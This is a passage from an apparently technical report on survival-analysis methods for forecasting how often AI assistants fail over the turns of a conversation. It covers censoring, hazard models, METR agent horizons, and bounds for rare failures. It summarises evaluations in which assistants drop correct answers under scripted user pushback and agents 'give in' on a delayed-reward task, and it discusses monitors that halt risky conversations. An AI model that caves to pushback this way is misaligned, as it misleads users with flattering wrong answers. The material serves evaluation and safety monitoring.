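1.00 × 2% + 0.50 × 2% + 0.25 × 4% + 0.10 × 8% = 4.8%.

This is the 48 in 1,000 from before, and it depends only on the logs. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* argues against going further, because the hypothetical distribution of failure times can't be worked out from the data unless the competing events are independent, and no test can establish that they are. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* notes that one minus the Kaplan-Meier estimate has been read as the risk in an ideal world without the other events. In *No cure for cure models*, Putter and Andersen (2026) criticise models that assume some patients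 can never have the event, and similarly prefer to estimate the cumulative incidence of every event from observed data.

This argument is persuasive in medicine, because a patient has little use for the risk of a relapse in a world where nobody dies of anything else. It is weaker for conversations, because the user could have sent another message, and a developer can run a test in which a simulated user always sends one. The hypothetical hazard therefore has a practical meaning here, although developers can't estimate it from the logs alone.

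### Bounds

If the 860 people who left early had all stayed, the four-turn failure rate could have been anywhere from 4.8%, if none of their conversations had failed, to 90.8%, if all of them had. Lin and colleagues used the lower end of such a range to check their estimates. They counted all discharged patients as alive and got a 30-day mortality of 24.6%, which was close to the truth because only one more death was found after final discharge. There is no reason to expect the lower end to be as accurate for conversations.

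A narrower range requires a judgement about how different the leavers are. Suppose that at every later turn they would have failed at some multiple of the hazard among those who stayed:

| Leavers' hazard relative to stayers' | Failure within four turns if everyone had stayed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 10.1% |
| 1 | 15.2% |
| 2 | 24.9% |
| 3 | 33.9% |

An analyst who believes leavers are between half and twice as risky should report a range of 10% to 25%. This range is wider than the interval from sampling error alone, and a larger sample would not shrink it.

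### Weighting by the probability of remaining

If the logs record something that predicts both leaving and failing, the conversations that stayed can stand in for similar ones that ended. Suppose that of the 980 conversations clean through turn 1, 314 opened with a hard question and 666 with an easy one:

| Opening question | Clean through turn 1 | Stayed for turn 2 | Failures at turn 2 | Weight |
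|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 314 | 50 | 5 | 6.28 |
| Easy | 666 | 450 | 5 | 1.48 |

Only 50 of the 314 hard conversations continued, so each of those 50 represents 314/50, or 6.28, conversations. Each easy conversation that continued represents 1.48. The weighted number of failures is 5 × 6.28 + 5 × 1.48 = 38.8, and dividing by 980 gives a hazard of 4.0%. The unweighted hazard is still 2%. These numbers match the earlier example, in which the leavers' hazard was 6%, so the weighted estimate is correct here.

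In general, let p(u) be the probability that a conversation with a given history continues after turn u. The weight at turn t is

w(t) = 1/[p(1) × p(2) × … × p(t − 1)],

and the weighted hazard is the total weight of the failures at turn t divided by the total weight of the conversations at risk there. Analysts usually estimate p(u) with a logistic regression on the features of the conversation so far.

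The method did well in the hospital study, where Lin and colleagues could use each patient's age, hospital and treatments, including whether the patient was on a ventilator. True 30-day mortality was 24.0%. The unweighted estimate was 43.1% and the weighted estimate was 22.8%, but the weighted estimate had a wide 95% interval, from 14.6% to 30.2%. The weighted estimate is also imprecise in the invented example, where weighting raises the standard error at turn 2 from 0.6 to 1.4 points, mainly because five failures in hard conversations receive most of the weight.

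According to Xuan and colleagues, weighting is unbiased when the models are right and the analyst has measured everything that influences both leaving and failing. The second condition is hard to meet with chat logs. A user's opinion of the assistant usually shows in the next message, and Biswas and Lin (2026) show in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* that a model can sort such messages into those that accept a reply, ask for support or dispute it. But a user who leaves sends no next message, so the logs lack the reaction that would best explain the departure.

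Every kind of conversation must also have some chance of continuing, a condition called positivity. A monitor that stops every conversation above some risk score violates this condition, because no similar conversations continue that could be weighted to represent the stopped ones. The developer can work around this by continuing a random sample of the stopped conversations offline with a simulated user, where a failure harms nobody.

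Weights become extreme well before positivity fails. A common remedy, stabilisation, multiplies each weight by an average probability of remaining. If that average depends only on the turn, it scales all weights at that turn equally, so the life table doesn't change, but stabilisation can still help the regression models in the next section.

Weighting also cannot extend the table beyond turn 4. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) proves that data determine the distribution of failure times only as far as some subjects remain under observation. Any figure for S(10) from these logs would come entirely from the curve the analyst chose to extend.

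### Recording why conversations end

The easiest improvement is to record the reason for ending, the last column of the turn-level table, in more detail. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated customers that Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, uses to test its support assistants. A simulated conversation ends when the customer's goal is met or looks unreachable, or when the conversation reaches a limit on turns or tool use. A simpler simulator used for comparison also stopped when the assistant handed the customer to a human.

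A conversation that ends at a turn limit is censored in the ordinary way, provided that the developer set the limit in advance. If a conversation ends because the goal looks unreachable, the ending is probably related to the assistant's mistakes, so treating it as unrelated to risk would underestimate the hazard. A handover to a human is a competing event, since the assistant gives no further replies. The handover may also be the failure itself. When Nubank tested its card-management assistant, for example, the grader looked for unnecessary handovers.

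Users seldom say why they end a conversation, but their reasons can sometimes be inferred from a message of thanks, a click on a rating button, a new chat that repeats the same question, or a switch to a human agent. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* recommends identifying what predicts loss to follow-up, then checking whether the same factors predict the event. For an assistant, that means comparing conversations that end after turn t with those that continue, using only features known by turn t. If complaints at turn 2 predict both leaving and later failure, the unweighted curve may be biased. Finding no predictors of leaving is mildly reassuring, but the cause may not have been recorded.

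The developer also needs a rule for deciding when a conversation is over. In *ShareChat*, a study of publicly shared chats, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT users took an average of 1,580 seconds, or 26 minutes, to reply, even excluding the slowest 1% of replies. Some people who seem to have left will return the next day. Conversations still open when the developer exports the logs should have their own code, because the export date determines where they end, not anything the user did.

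### How long conversations are

Published conversation lengths vary widely with the product and with how the data were collected. WildChat's users got free access to the models in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish their chats. ShareChat contains conversations that users of five assistants chose to share publicly. Alcobaça and colleagues report on real customers of Nubank's card-delivery support, and *PIPPA* (2023) contains role-play chats from the companion service Character.AI.

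| Conversations | Mean turns | Median turns | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (Zhao and colleagues) | 2.5 | 1 | 3.7% exceed 10 turns |
| ShareChat (Yan and colleagues) | 4.6 | 2 | some run to hundreds of turns |
| Nubank support (Alcobaça and colleagues) | not given | 3 | 95th percentile is 10 turns |
| Character.AI role-play (*PIPPA*) | 40.4 | 10 | longest has 11,491 turns |

Even within ShareChat, the mean ranges from 1.4 turns on Perplexity, which people use like a search engine, to 5.3 on ChatGPT. People probably share conversations they found interesting, so ShareChat may overstate typical lengths. WildChat's average has also changed, with Yan and colleagues reporting a mean of 1.6 turns for a later edition that has three times as many conversations.

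Some differences come from how researchers count. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) reports that 27.7% of conversations in another shared collection ended within two turns and about 65.5% within ten. It counts each message as a turn, so these are one and five turns as this report counts them. The researchers also removed unusually long conversations as outliers before plotting the lengths, which makes the chart easier to read. Doing the same in a failure forecast would remove the conversations in which the assistant has the most chances to fail.

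Biswas and Lin count only replies that a user answered, which removes single-turn conversations altogether. Their means are 6.9 for ShareChat and 3.3 for WildChat, well above the figures for the full collections, even though leaving out the unanswered last reply shortens each remaining conversation by one turn. (They also kept only English conversations, which may account for part of the gap.)

Test sets can't replace missing usage data. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) points out that the public dataset PRISM, like any collection whose protocol requires several turns, can't show how often people would naturally continue. The lengths of Nubank's simulated customer conversations also partly reflect the test's design, since about a quarter of them reached the cap of eight turns.

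### From a hazard to a per-conversation rate

A developer who knows the hazard and how long conversations last can calculate the share of conversations that will contain a failure. If q(L) is the share that would last L turns in the absence of a failure, then

share with a failure = sum over L of q(L) × (1 − S(L)).

Take a constant hazard of 0.1% a turn and a product with mostly short conversations:

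| Length | Share of conversations | Chance of a failure | Failures per 10,000 conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 turns | 80% | 0.20% | 16 | 23% |
| 20 turns | 18% | 1.98% | 36 | 50% |
| 100 turns | 2% | 9.52% | 19 | 27% |

Overall, 0.71% of conversations fail, and the longest 2% account for about 27% of those failures. A developer who assumed every conversation had the median length of two turns would forecast a failure rate of 0.20%, which is too low by a factor of three and a half.

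The mean length of 7.2 turns does better, giving 0.72%. It works here because the hazard is tiny. At 1% a turn, the mean length gives 7.0%, but the true figure is 6.1%, because a very long conversation adds many turns to the mean but can have only one first failure. If the hazard is constant, the estimate from the mean length is never too low, but it can be far too high when a few conversations are enormous, as on Character.AI.

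The result is sensitive to the hazard at late turns, where there is usually the least evidence. If the hazard doubled to 0.2% after turn 20, the change would affect only the longest 2% of conversations, but it would raise the overall failure rate to 0.85% and those conversations' share of failures to 39%. In a log of 10,000 conversations, about 200 would continue past turn 20. After that turn, they would have about 15 first failures if the hazard stayed at 0.1% and about 29 if it doubled. That difference is usually large enough to detect the change, but not to tell at which turn it began.

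The formula assumes that long and short conversations have the same hazard at the same turn. When hazards and lengths come from the same logs, the developer can avoid this assumption by multiplying the share at risk at each turn by that turn's hazard and adding the results, as in the calculation of 4.8%. The assumption matters when the lengths come from elsewhere, as when a test's hazard is combined with WildChat's lengths. Recorded lengths will also be too short if users tend to leave after a failure. This hardly matters when fewer than 1% of conversations fail, but it would distort the result badly if most did.

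The sampling method changes the measured rate in a similar way. Williams and colleagues draw user turns uniformly, so in this example 28% of their sample would come from the longest 2% of conversations. Sheahan and Carroll draw whole conversations and regenerate only the last reply, so those long conversations would make up 2% of their sample. If the failure rate is 0.1% per reply and doubles after turn 20, sampling turns would give about 0.122% and sampling last replies about 0.102%. The higher figure is better for predicting the total number of bad replies, because sampling turns counts each reply as often as it occurs in use.

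## Choosing a model of how risk changes over a conversation

A life table estimates the hazard at each turn separately. It does not use what the user has written, and it gives no estimate for turns that no conversation in the logs has reached. A hazard model addresses these limits by assuming a pattern, either in how risk changes from turn to turn or in how it depends on features of the conversation. Models with different assumptions can fit the same logs about equally well and still give very different forecasts.

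### The shape of the hazard over time

The simplest assumption is that the hazard is the same at every turn:

h(t) = p, and so S(t) = (1 − p)^t.

The best estimate of p is the number of first failures divided by the total number of turns at risk. The life table of 1,000 invented conversations had 48 failures in 1,850 turns at risk, which gives 2.6%.

The Weibull model adds a parameter k, the shape, which lets the hazard rise or fall steadily:

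S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k).

The scale λ sets how soon failures occur overall. The hazard at turn t is 1 − S(t)/S(t − 1). It falls over the conversation if k is below 1, stays constant if k equals 1, and rises if k is above 1. For the same 1,000 conversations, the best-fitting k is about 1.5, with a standard error of 0.2.

| Turn | At risk | Failures in the logs | Expected, constant hazard | Expected, Weibull |
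|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| 2 | 500 | 10 | 13.0 | 15.7 |
| 3 | 250 | 10 | 6.5 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 100 | 8 | 2.6 | 4.8 |

The constant hazard model predicts too many failures at turns 1 and 2 and too few afterwards. It predicts 2.6 failures at turn 4, but there were 8, which is more than chance would plausibly produce. The Weibull model's errors are small enough to be due to chance. A common check on the Weibull is to plot log(−log S(t)) against log t, which gives a straight line of slope k if the model is right. Here the slope between neighbouring turns rises from 1.0 to 1.7 to 2.5, so the line bends, but 48 failures are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the bend.

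The constant-hazard model predicts that 23% of conversations will have failed by turn 10, and the Weibull model predicts 42%. The logs stop at turn 4, so they can't be used to check either prediction. The constant-hazard model's poor fit is a reason to distrust the 23%, but the Weibull model's good fit over four turns is only weak support for the 42%.

A Weibull hazard can't switch between rising and falling. The log-logistic model, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/λ)^k), has a hazard that rises to a peak and then falls if k is above 1. Neither model can describe a risk that is high at the start, low in the middle and high again at the end.

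A free hazard can take any shape. It has a separate parameter α(t) for each turn, and logistic regression adds the features x(t) known before the reply, with weights β:

log[h(t)/(1 − h(t))] = α(t) + β · x(t).

The left side of this model, Cox's version for discrete time, is the log odds of failure. Without features, the model reproduces the life table exactly. To include features, the analyst fits an ordinary logistic regression to the turn-level table, where a feature can change value at every turn.

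Suppose the weight on "the user has objected" is 0.69, which doubles the odds of failure. An objection then raises a hazard of 2% to 3.9%, and a hazard of 50% to 67%. The model applies the same doubling at turn 2 and at turn 20. To test whether the effect is really constant, an analyst can take conversations with an objection and compare observed with predicted failures, separately for early and late turns. The analyst can also let the weight vary by turn and see whether forecasts for new conversations improve.

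This freedom requires many parameters. The estimated hazard is exactly zero at a turn with no failures, so analysts usually merge late turns or fit a smooth curve through the α(t).

### The delayed-reward experiment

The waiting task of Bogdanov and colleagues is a good example of a free hazard in use. They adapted it from the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. The experiment covered eight models, all since superseded, and 84,540 runs of up to 20 steps. It varied the age of the model's persona, how much that persona liked marshmallows, whether the model saw other agents' choices, and whether it had to question itself with a tool before deciding. Runs ended early 17.6% of the time, and more than a third of those ended at the first step.

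The logistic regression had a parameter for each step and indicators for the model and the conditions. A child persona multiplied the odds of giving in by 8.65 compared with an adult one, and a senior persona by 5.60. A persona with no stated feeling about marshmallows had 0.24 times the odds of one that craved them. Requiring the agent to question itself raised the odds by a factor of 1.10, and seeing other agents made almost no difference.

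An odds ratio of 8.65 would raise a hazard of 0.7% to 5.7%, and a hazard of 6.2% to 36%. The regression applies the same ratio at every step, but the personas' effect was probably stronger early on. In the experiment's survival curves, removing the personas mostly suppressed the early spike and left a flatter hazard.

The models also differed in the shape of their hazards, which Bogdanov and colleagues plot by step:

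| Hazard over the 20 steps | Models | Early endings with a classified rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Low and nearly flat | GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku | 15 and 267 |
| Concentrated in the first two or three steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4,545 |
| High at the start, rising again from about step 14 | Llama 3.1 8B, Devstral Small | 2,123 and 1,183 |

Some of the other models are grouped less consistently. Qwen3-235B, for example, is listed with the nearly flat models in one place and with the early-spike models in another. But an indicator for each model shifts its log-odds by the same amount at every step, so it can't capture the difference between Gemini's pattern and Llama's. A forecaster would need separate step parameters for each model, or at least for each group.

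A pooled Weibull curve, drawn through the overall figures for the first and last steps, has a shape of about 0.37 and a hazard that declines to about 0.4% by step 20. This curve would be badly misleading for Llama 3.1 8B, whose risk rises in the late steps, where the curve is lowest.

Bogdanov and colleagues also report a median of about 17 steps to giving in among the runs that ended early, but their other figures rule this out, so it is not evidence that most failures came late. The average run lasted 16.47 steps, and the 82.4% of runs that never gave in contribute at least 15.7 steps to that average. The runs that ended early must therefore have averaged fewer than five steps each, whereas a median of 17 would require an average of at least 8.5.

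The rationales that models wrote just before giving in also changed over time. Craving or impulse was the main theme in 42.6% of rationales from the first six steps but only 16.0% from the last six, when fatigue and weighing of costs were more common. The rationales may not reflect what caused the choice, but if early and late failures differ in kind, it makes sense to fit a separate hazard for each.

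### Why a falling hazard need not mean that the assistant improves

Suppose that half of all conversations have a hazard of 10% at every turn and the other half have a hazard of 1%. No conversation becomes safer as it goes on, but the average hazard falls:

| Turn | Share of at-risk conversations with the 10% hazard | Average hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 30% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 14% | 2.3% |

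The riskier conversations fail sooner, so those that remain are increasingly the ones that were safer from the start. Fitting a Weibull model to these data would give a shape parameter below 1, even though each conversation has a constant hazard.

For the same reason, the average hazard can fall even when both hazards rise. If each grew by 3% of its value every turn, they would be about 75% higher by turn 20, at 17.5% and 1.75%, but the average would fall from 5.5% to 3.0%.

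The falling average is the correct forecast for a monitor that has only the turn number. It becomes misleading when someone acts as though each turn without a failure made the assistant safer. A developer might put ten harmless exchanges before a difficult request to lower the risk of failure. In this example that would not work, because the difficult conversations are just as risky at turn 11 as at turn 1.

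If the analyst knows what distinguishes the two groups, such as the topic, recording it solves the problem. Otherwise, a model can include a frailty, an unobserved factor that varies between conversations and multiplies the hazard throughout each one. But if each conversation is run only once, a frailty model must rely on assumptions about the frailty's distribution or the hazard's shape to distinguish differences in risk between conversations from risk that falls within each conversation.

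### The dispute over AI agents

The same ambiguity underlies a disagreement about AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks. The data come from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do by running agents on tasks, mostly in software. METR also records how long each task takes a person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a person takes, at which the agent succeeds in half of its attempts.

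*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, and the horizon for 80% success should be log 0.8/log 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15. Ord thought this close enough, given the noise, and suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them can make the whole attempt fail.

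Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The shape parameter was about 0.37 for people and below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. He interpreted the values for models to mean that agents get better over the course of a task instead of accumulating errors. The Weibull curve was the better fit for seven models, and METR's own log-logistic curve was the better fit for another seven. Hamilton also warned that in these data a task's length and its difficulty are almost the same thing.

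Within two weeks, Ord changed his mind and wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate", mainly because the Weibull shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. The change matters most where failure must be rare. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, a constant hazard implies 99% success on tasks of about 52 seconds, while a Weibull with a shape of 0.6 implies about 3 seconds. The log-logistic curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull does, and Ord concluded that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. Even the 50% horizon, which is easier to estimate, fell by up to 20% for recent models when METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its fitting.

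His 2025 paper had already identified the weak point in a footnote. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, an average over tasks will show a falling hazard even when the hazard within each task is constant. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that any log-logistic or Weibull success curve with a shape of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, or from tasks whose hazards rise. A shape below 1 in METR's data is therefore no evidence that risk falls during a task.

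Running each task more than once helps. If every task has a constant hazard, the chance that two independent runs both succeed on tasks of length t equals the chance that one run succeeds on tasks of length 2t. More generally, if the hazard within each task has Weibull shape k, and difficulty has the same distribution at every length, then

chance that both runs succeed at length t = chance that one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t.

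The hazard is falling if the multiplier is above 2 and rising if it is below 2. For five leading models in METR's older data release, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the multiplier was between 1.18 and 1.35, and every confidence interval was below 2. For these estimates, Zhao paired runs from different batches because runs launched together may share faults that make them agree too often, which would look like a rising hazard.

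The evidence for a rising hazard is still weak. In the newer release, only three of the five leading models with enough data gave the same result, and when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on, none of ten models did. The calculation also treats a one-hour task as if it were the first hour of a two-hour task. If difficulty for the agent grows faster than human time, the multiplier will be below 2 even if risk never rises within a task. The evidence for a falling hazard is even weaker, because none of the main repeated-run analyses found one for any model.

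None of these shapes applies directly to conversations, because task minutes are not turns. METR's curve compares different tasks, each with one outcome at the end, so nobody observes the risk at minute 30 of an hour-long task, whereas a conversation has an outcome at every turn. The minutes also measure how long a person takes, not how long the agent does, and METR (2026) stresses that a time horizon isn't the length of time an AI can work independently. In a conversation, the user also keeps adding new messages, which may be harder or more hostile than the last.

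Studies that count an agent's own steps come closer, but they can have the same problem. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the hazard accelerates from step to step. Its baseline projections are meant to assume a fixed reliability per step, which implies a constant hazard. They give success rates of 42% after 8 steps, 36% after 15, 30% after 30 and 24% after 100, so the hazard is about 2.2% a step between steps 8 and 15 but only 0.3% between steps 30 and 100. Averaging over systems with different reliabilities would produce this decline.

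Repeated runs are easier to interpret for conversations than for METR's tasks. In the example with hazards of 10% and 1%, 62.7% of conversations finish turn 10 without a failure. If a tester runs each script twice, both runs do so for 47.0% of scripts. If all scripts were equally risky and the hazard fell within each conversation, the figure would be 0.627², or 39.3%. With enough runs of each script, the tester can instead make a life table for every script.

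### Cox models, accelerated failure time and forests

Logistic regression is only one way to bring in features. The Cox model multiplies an unspecified baseline hazard by a factor that depends on the features:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β · x(t)).

To estimate β, the method calculates, for each failure, the probability that it would happen in that conversation rather than in any other at risk at the same moment. For example, if three conversations have had zero, one and two objections, and each objection doubles the hazard, their hazards are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. If one of them fails, the chance that it is the one with two objections is 4/7. The baseline h₀(t) cancels out, so it can have any shape.

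The model assumes proportional hazards, meaning that a feature multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every turn. Analysts usually check this assumption with Schoenfeld residuals. For each failure, the residual is the feature's value in the conversation that failed minus its expected value among the conversations at risk at that turn. If the residuals drift up or down over the turns, the feature's effect is changing.

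Cox's main model treats time as continuous, so that two failures almost never coincide. In an eight-round test, hundreds may come in the same round, and the usual approximations for ties become poor. Multiplying a large hazard can also give a probability above 1. The version for turns avoids both problems by raising the chance of no failure to a power:

h(t) = 1 − (1 − h₀(t))^exp(β · x(t)).

At small hazards, this and logistic regression give nearly the same forecasts.

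An accelerated failure time model describes the failure turn T directly:

log T = β · x + σε.

Here ε is random variation and σ sets its size. Features scale the time to failure. If β · x rises by 0.69, every percentile of the failure turn doubles, so a median of 4 becomes 8. The distribution chosen for ε determines whether T is Weibull, log-normal or log-logistic. If that distribution is wrong, the predicted survival curve will cross or diverge from the Kaplan-Meier curve for the same group. This basic form gives each conversation one fixed set of features, so it suits facts known at the start, such as the topic, much better than facts that change with every message.

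A random survival forest assumes no formula for how risk changes over a conversation. It grows many decision trees, each on a random resample of the conversations, and each tree splits its conversations into groups whose survival differs as much as possible. Within each final group, the forest divides the number of failures at each turn, d(u), by the number of conversations still at risk, n(u), and sums these ratios through turn t to get a cumulative hazard H(t). It then averages H(t) over the trees and takes exp(−H(t)) as the survival probability. A forest can find combinations of features that nobody specified, but it needs many failures and can't forecast beyond the last turn in its data. If it does much better on the conversations it was trained on than on new ones, it has fitted noise.

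### How the models compared on scripted pushback

Li and colleagues tried Cox models, accelerated failure time models and a random survival forest on the same conversations. The data covered 36,951 turns from nine models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4, which newer models have since replaced. The 700 questions covered 39 subjects, from elementary to professional level. After the model answered correctly, the user sent up to eight challenges based on fixed templates. Some just asked whether the model was sure, while others proposed a wrong answer, claimed expertise or said that most people disagreed.

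The main features were three measures of drift, or change in meaning between the user's messages. A program turned each message into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that messages with similar meanings had similar embeddings. The distance between two messages was one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction. Prompt-to-prompt drift was the distance between the latest message and the one before. Context-to-prompt drift was the distance between the latest message and the average of all earlier ones. Cumulative drift was the sum of the prompt-to-prompt distances so far. The models also used message length, subject, difficulty and which assistant was answering.

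The comparison used the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of conversations in which the one that failed sooner also had the higher predicted risk. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model | C-index on held-out conversations |
|---|---|
| Cox | 0.861 |
| Cox with a separate drift effect for each assistant | 0.868 |
| Weibull accelerated failure time | 0.874 |
| Log-logistic accelerated failure time | 0.874 |
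| Log-normal accelerated failure time | 0.872 |
| Random survival forest | 0.845 |

The models' results are close, and the simplest accelerated failure time models did at least as well as a forest with 53 features and 500 trees. They also had lower Brier scores than the Cox models, meaning their predicted probabilities had less error.

Li and colleagues attribute this success to a violation of the proportional hazards assumption. The Schoenfeld check gave p-values of 0.032 and 0.021 for prompt-to-prompt drift in the two Cox models, so the effect of drift does seem to change over the rounds. But the Weibull accelerated failure time model also has proportional hazards. Its hazard is k × t^(k − 1) × exp(−k β · x), so the ratio of hazards between two conversations is the same at every t, and dropping the assumption can't be why the model did better. Li and colleagues also conclude that risk accelerates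 during a conversation. The check doesn't show this, because a Cox baseline hazard can rise or fall in any way without violating the assumption.

A more likely reason for the strong ranking is that the accelerated failure time models used features summarising the whole conversation. A monitor doesn't have those features mid-conversation, so the C-index of 0.874 doesn't show how well the models would perform live.

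The alert test is closer to live use. Alerts came before 76% of failures and in 19% of safe conversations. About 67 out of 77 alerts were correct, but largely because most of the conversations failed. In a product where 1% of conversations fail, the same rates would give 76 correct alerts and about 1,900 false ones for every 10,000 conversations, so about 4% of alerts would be correct. The samples are also small. With 52 safe conversations, the true false-alert rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 32%.

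### Does accumulated drift protect?

According to Li and colleagues, sudden changes in meaning from one prompt to the next raise the risk of failure, while drift that accumulates over the conversation lowers it. In their Cox model, the hazard ratio for prompt-to-prompt drift ranged from about 1.2 for Gemini to 4.6 for GPT-4o, and the ratio for cumulative drift ranged from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. They suggest that an assistant that has handled several shifts without failing may have adapted to them.

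Any such result in the accelerated failure time models has a simpler explanation. Cumulative drift is the sum of the distances between consecutive messages, so it grows with almost every round a conversation survives. Suppose that drift has no effect, every conversation has the same hazard, and each message is 0.5 away from the one before. A conversation that fails in round 2 ends with a total of 0.5, and one that survives all eight rounds ends with 3.5. In a regression of failure time on the total, drift would appear strongly protective, but only because conversations that last longer accumulate more of it.

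This can't explain the Cox results if the features were updated each round, as the published formula specifies. A Cox model compares only conversations in the same round, and in this example those would all have the same total. Mixed risk could still produce the result. Suppose half of conversations are fragile and half are robust. Strong challenges, which cause a large shift in meaning, make 40% of fragile conversations and 4% of robust ones fail, while mild challenges make 10% and 1% fail. After four strong challenges, 13% of the surviving conversations are fragile, compared with 41% after four mild ones. If the next challenge is mild for everyone, the hazard is 2.2% for conversations with high past drift and 4.7% for those with low past drift. Past drift appears to halve the risk, although it didn't change any individual conversation's risk of failing at that challenge.

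A frailty term is meant to deal with this. Li and colleagues include one in their basic Cox model, but not in the version that produced the hazard ratios, which has separate drift effects for each assistant. They also say in an appendix that they use the Cox ratios for drift mainly as descriptive summaries, which is more cautious than their conclusion that gradual drift makes models more robust. Contrary to that conclusion, they elsewhere label the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift as high-risk and report a median survival of 4.2 rounds for it, against at least 7.8 for the low-risk group.

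Sudden drift is a more plausible warning sign, but its meaning is also uncertain. With eight fixed templates, the distance between two messages depends heavily on which template follows which. A large jump may only mean that the user has just proposed a wrong answer, and the listed features don't include the type of challenge.

A fairer test would start at a fixed point, such as the end of round 3, and include only conversations still running without a failure. It would measure drift up to that round and check whether that drift predicts failures in rounds 4 to 8 once the model also accounts for the challenges the user has sent and will send. Running each script several times would show whether conversations with high past drift were robust from the start. Until someone does this, a monitor shouldn't use accumulated drift as a reason to lower its forecast of failure.

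For most turn-by-turn forecasts, logistic regression on the turn-level table is the best starting point. It preserves the order of events as long as each row contains only what was known before the reply, it allows a hazard of any shape, and it outputs the probability the forecaster needs. If the forecast must extend past the observed turns, a Weibull or log-logistic curve is worth adding. Fitting both is preferable, because the difference between their forecasts gives some idea of how much the answer depends on the choice of curve. A forest is worth using only if it forecasts new conversations better than the regression does.

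## Forecasting failures too rare to observe often

Fitting a hazard model requires observed failures, but a test of an assistant that rarely fails may not produce any. Suppose testers grade 3,000 turns, six in each of 500 conversations, and find no failures. The life-table estimate of the hazard is then zero, with a standard error of zero, so it doesn't show how large the true hazard might be.

### What zero failures can rule out

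If the hazard is h at every turn, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 turns is (1 − h)^3000, or about e^(−3000h). The 95% upper bound is the hazard at which this chance drops to 5%:

3000h = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and so h ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%.

If a test of n turns finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the hazard per turn is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Any higher hazard would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. If the test finds failures, the 3 becomes 4.74 for one failure, 6.30 for two and 7.75 for three. A single failure in 3,000 turns would therefore raise the bound from 0.1% to 0.16%.

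A developer who wants to show that the hazard is below 0.05% therefore needs 6,000 turns without a failure. Even if the true hazard is half that limit, there is a 78% chance of at least one failure in those turns, so the product will usually fail the test. With 24,000 turns, the developer can accept up to six failures, which raises the chance of passing from 22% to 61%.

The upper bound is not a forecast, because the true hazard is probably well below it. A common way to get a single number is the Jeffreys estimate, which adds half a failure and half a success to the data. For K failures in N turns it is

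(K + ½)/(N + 1), which here is 0.5/3,001, or about 0.017%.

Williams and colleagues apply this formula to their counts so that a kind of failure absent from the sample still gets a forecast above zero. Over 20 turns, a hazard of 0.017% per turn means a failure in 0.33% of conversations, and the upper bound of 0.1% per turn means a failure in 2.0%.

When K is zero, the numerator comes entirely from the prior, the assumption about the hazard made before seeing any data. Jeffreys's prior, which puts extra weight on rates near zero, gives 0.017%. A uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, gives 1/3,002, or 0.033%, twice as much. The 95% upper limit is 0.064% with Jeffreys's prior and 0.1% with the uniform prior. A forecaster who reports 0.017% should also report the prior and the upper limit.

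### Why 3,000 turns may count for less

The 3,000 turns come from only 500 conversations, which can greatly reduce the evidence they provide about per-turn prevalence, since that measure counts repeat failures. If a conversation that fails once tends to fail at every turn, its six turns provide little more evidence than one. A standard approximation of the effective sample size divides the number of turns by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of turns per conversation and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two turns in the same conversation.

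| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent turns | 95% upper bound on prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 500 | 0.6% |

Estimating ρ requires data from a test in which failures occurred. The many repeat failures in Jamil and Schmitt's medication test suggest that this correlation can be substantial.

First failures are easier to deal with, because a conversation can have only one. With no failures in 500 six-turn conversations, the upper bound on the share that fail within six turns is 3/500, or 0.6%. That averages 0.1% a turn, however strongly the turns affect each other. The hazard at a particular turn is much less certain, because only 500 of the 3,000 turns are sixth turns. The hazard at turn 6 could therefore be as high as 0.6%. In ordinary logs, where perhaps 100 conversations reach turn 6, it could be as high as 3%.

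The conversations may also resemble each other. If the testers ran 50 scripts ten times each, and the result depends almost entirely on the script, they have about 50 independent observations. Up to 6% of similar scripts could then lead to a failure.

### Pooling turns and failure types

Estimating each turn separately gives many zeros, and combining all turns assumes that they have the same hazard. Partial pooling is a compromise. The analyst chooses a prior mean μ and decides how many turns of evidence, m, it should be worth. For a group of turns with d failures among n turns at risk, the estimate is

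h = (d + mμ)/(n + m).

In this invented example, an earlier version of the assistant had a hazard of 0.1%, which serves as the prior mean:

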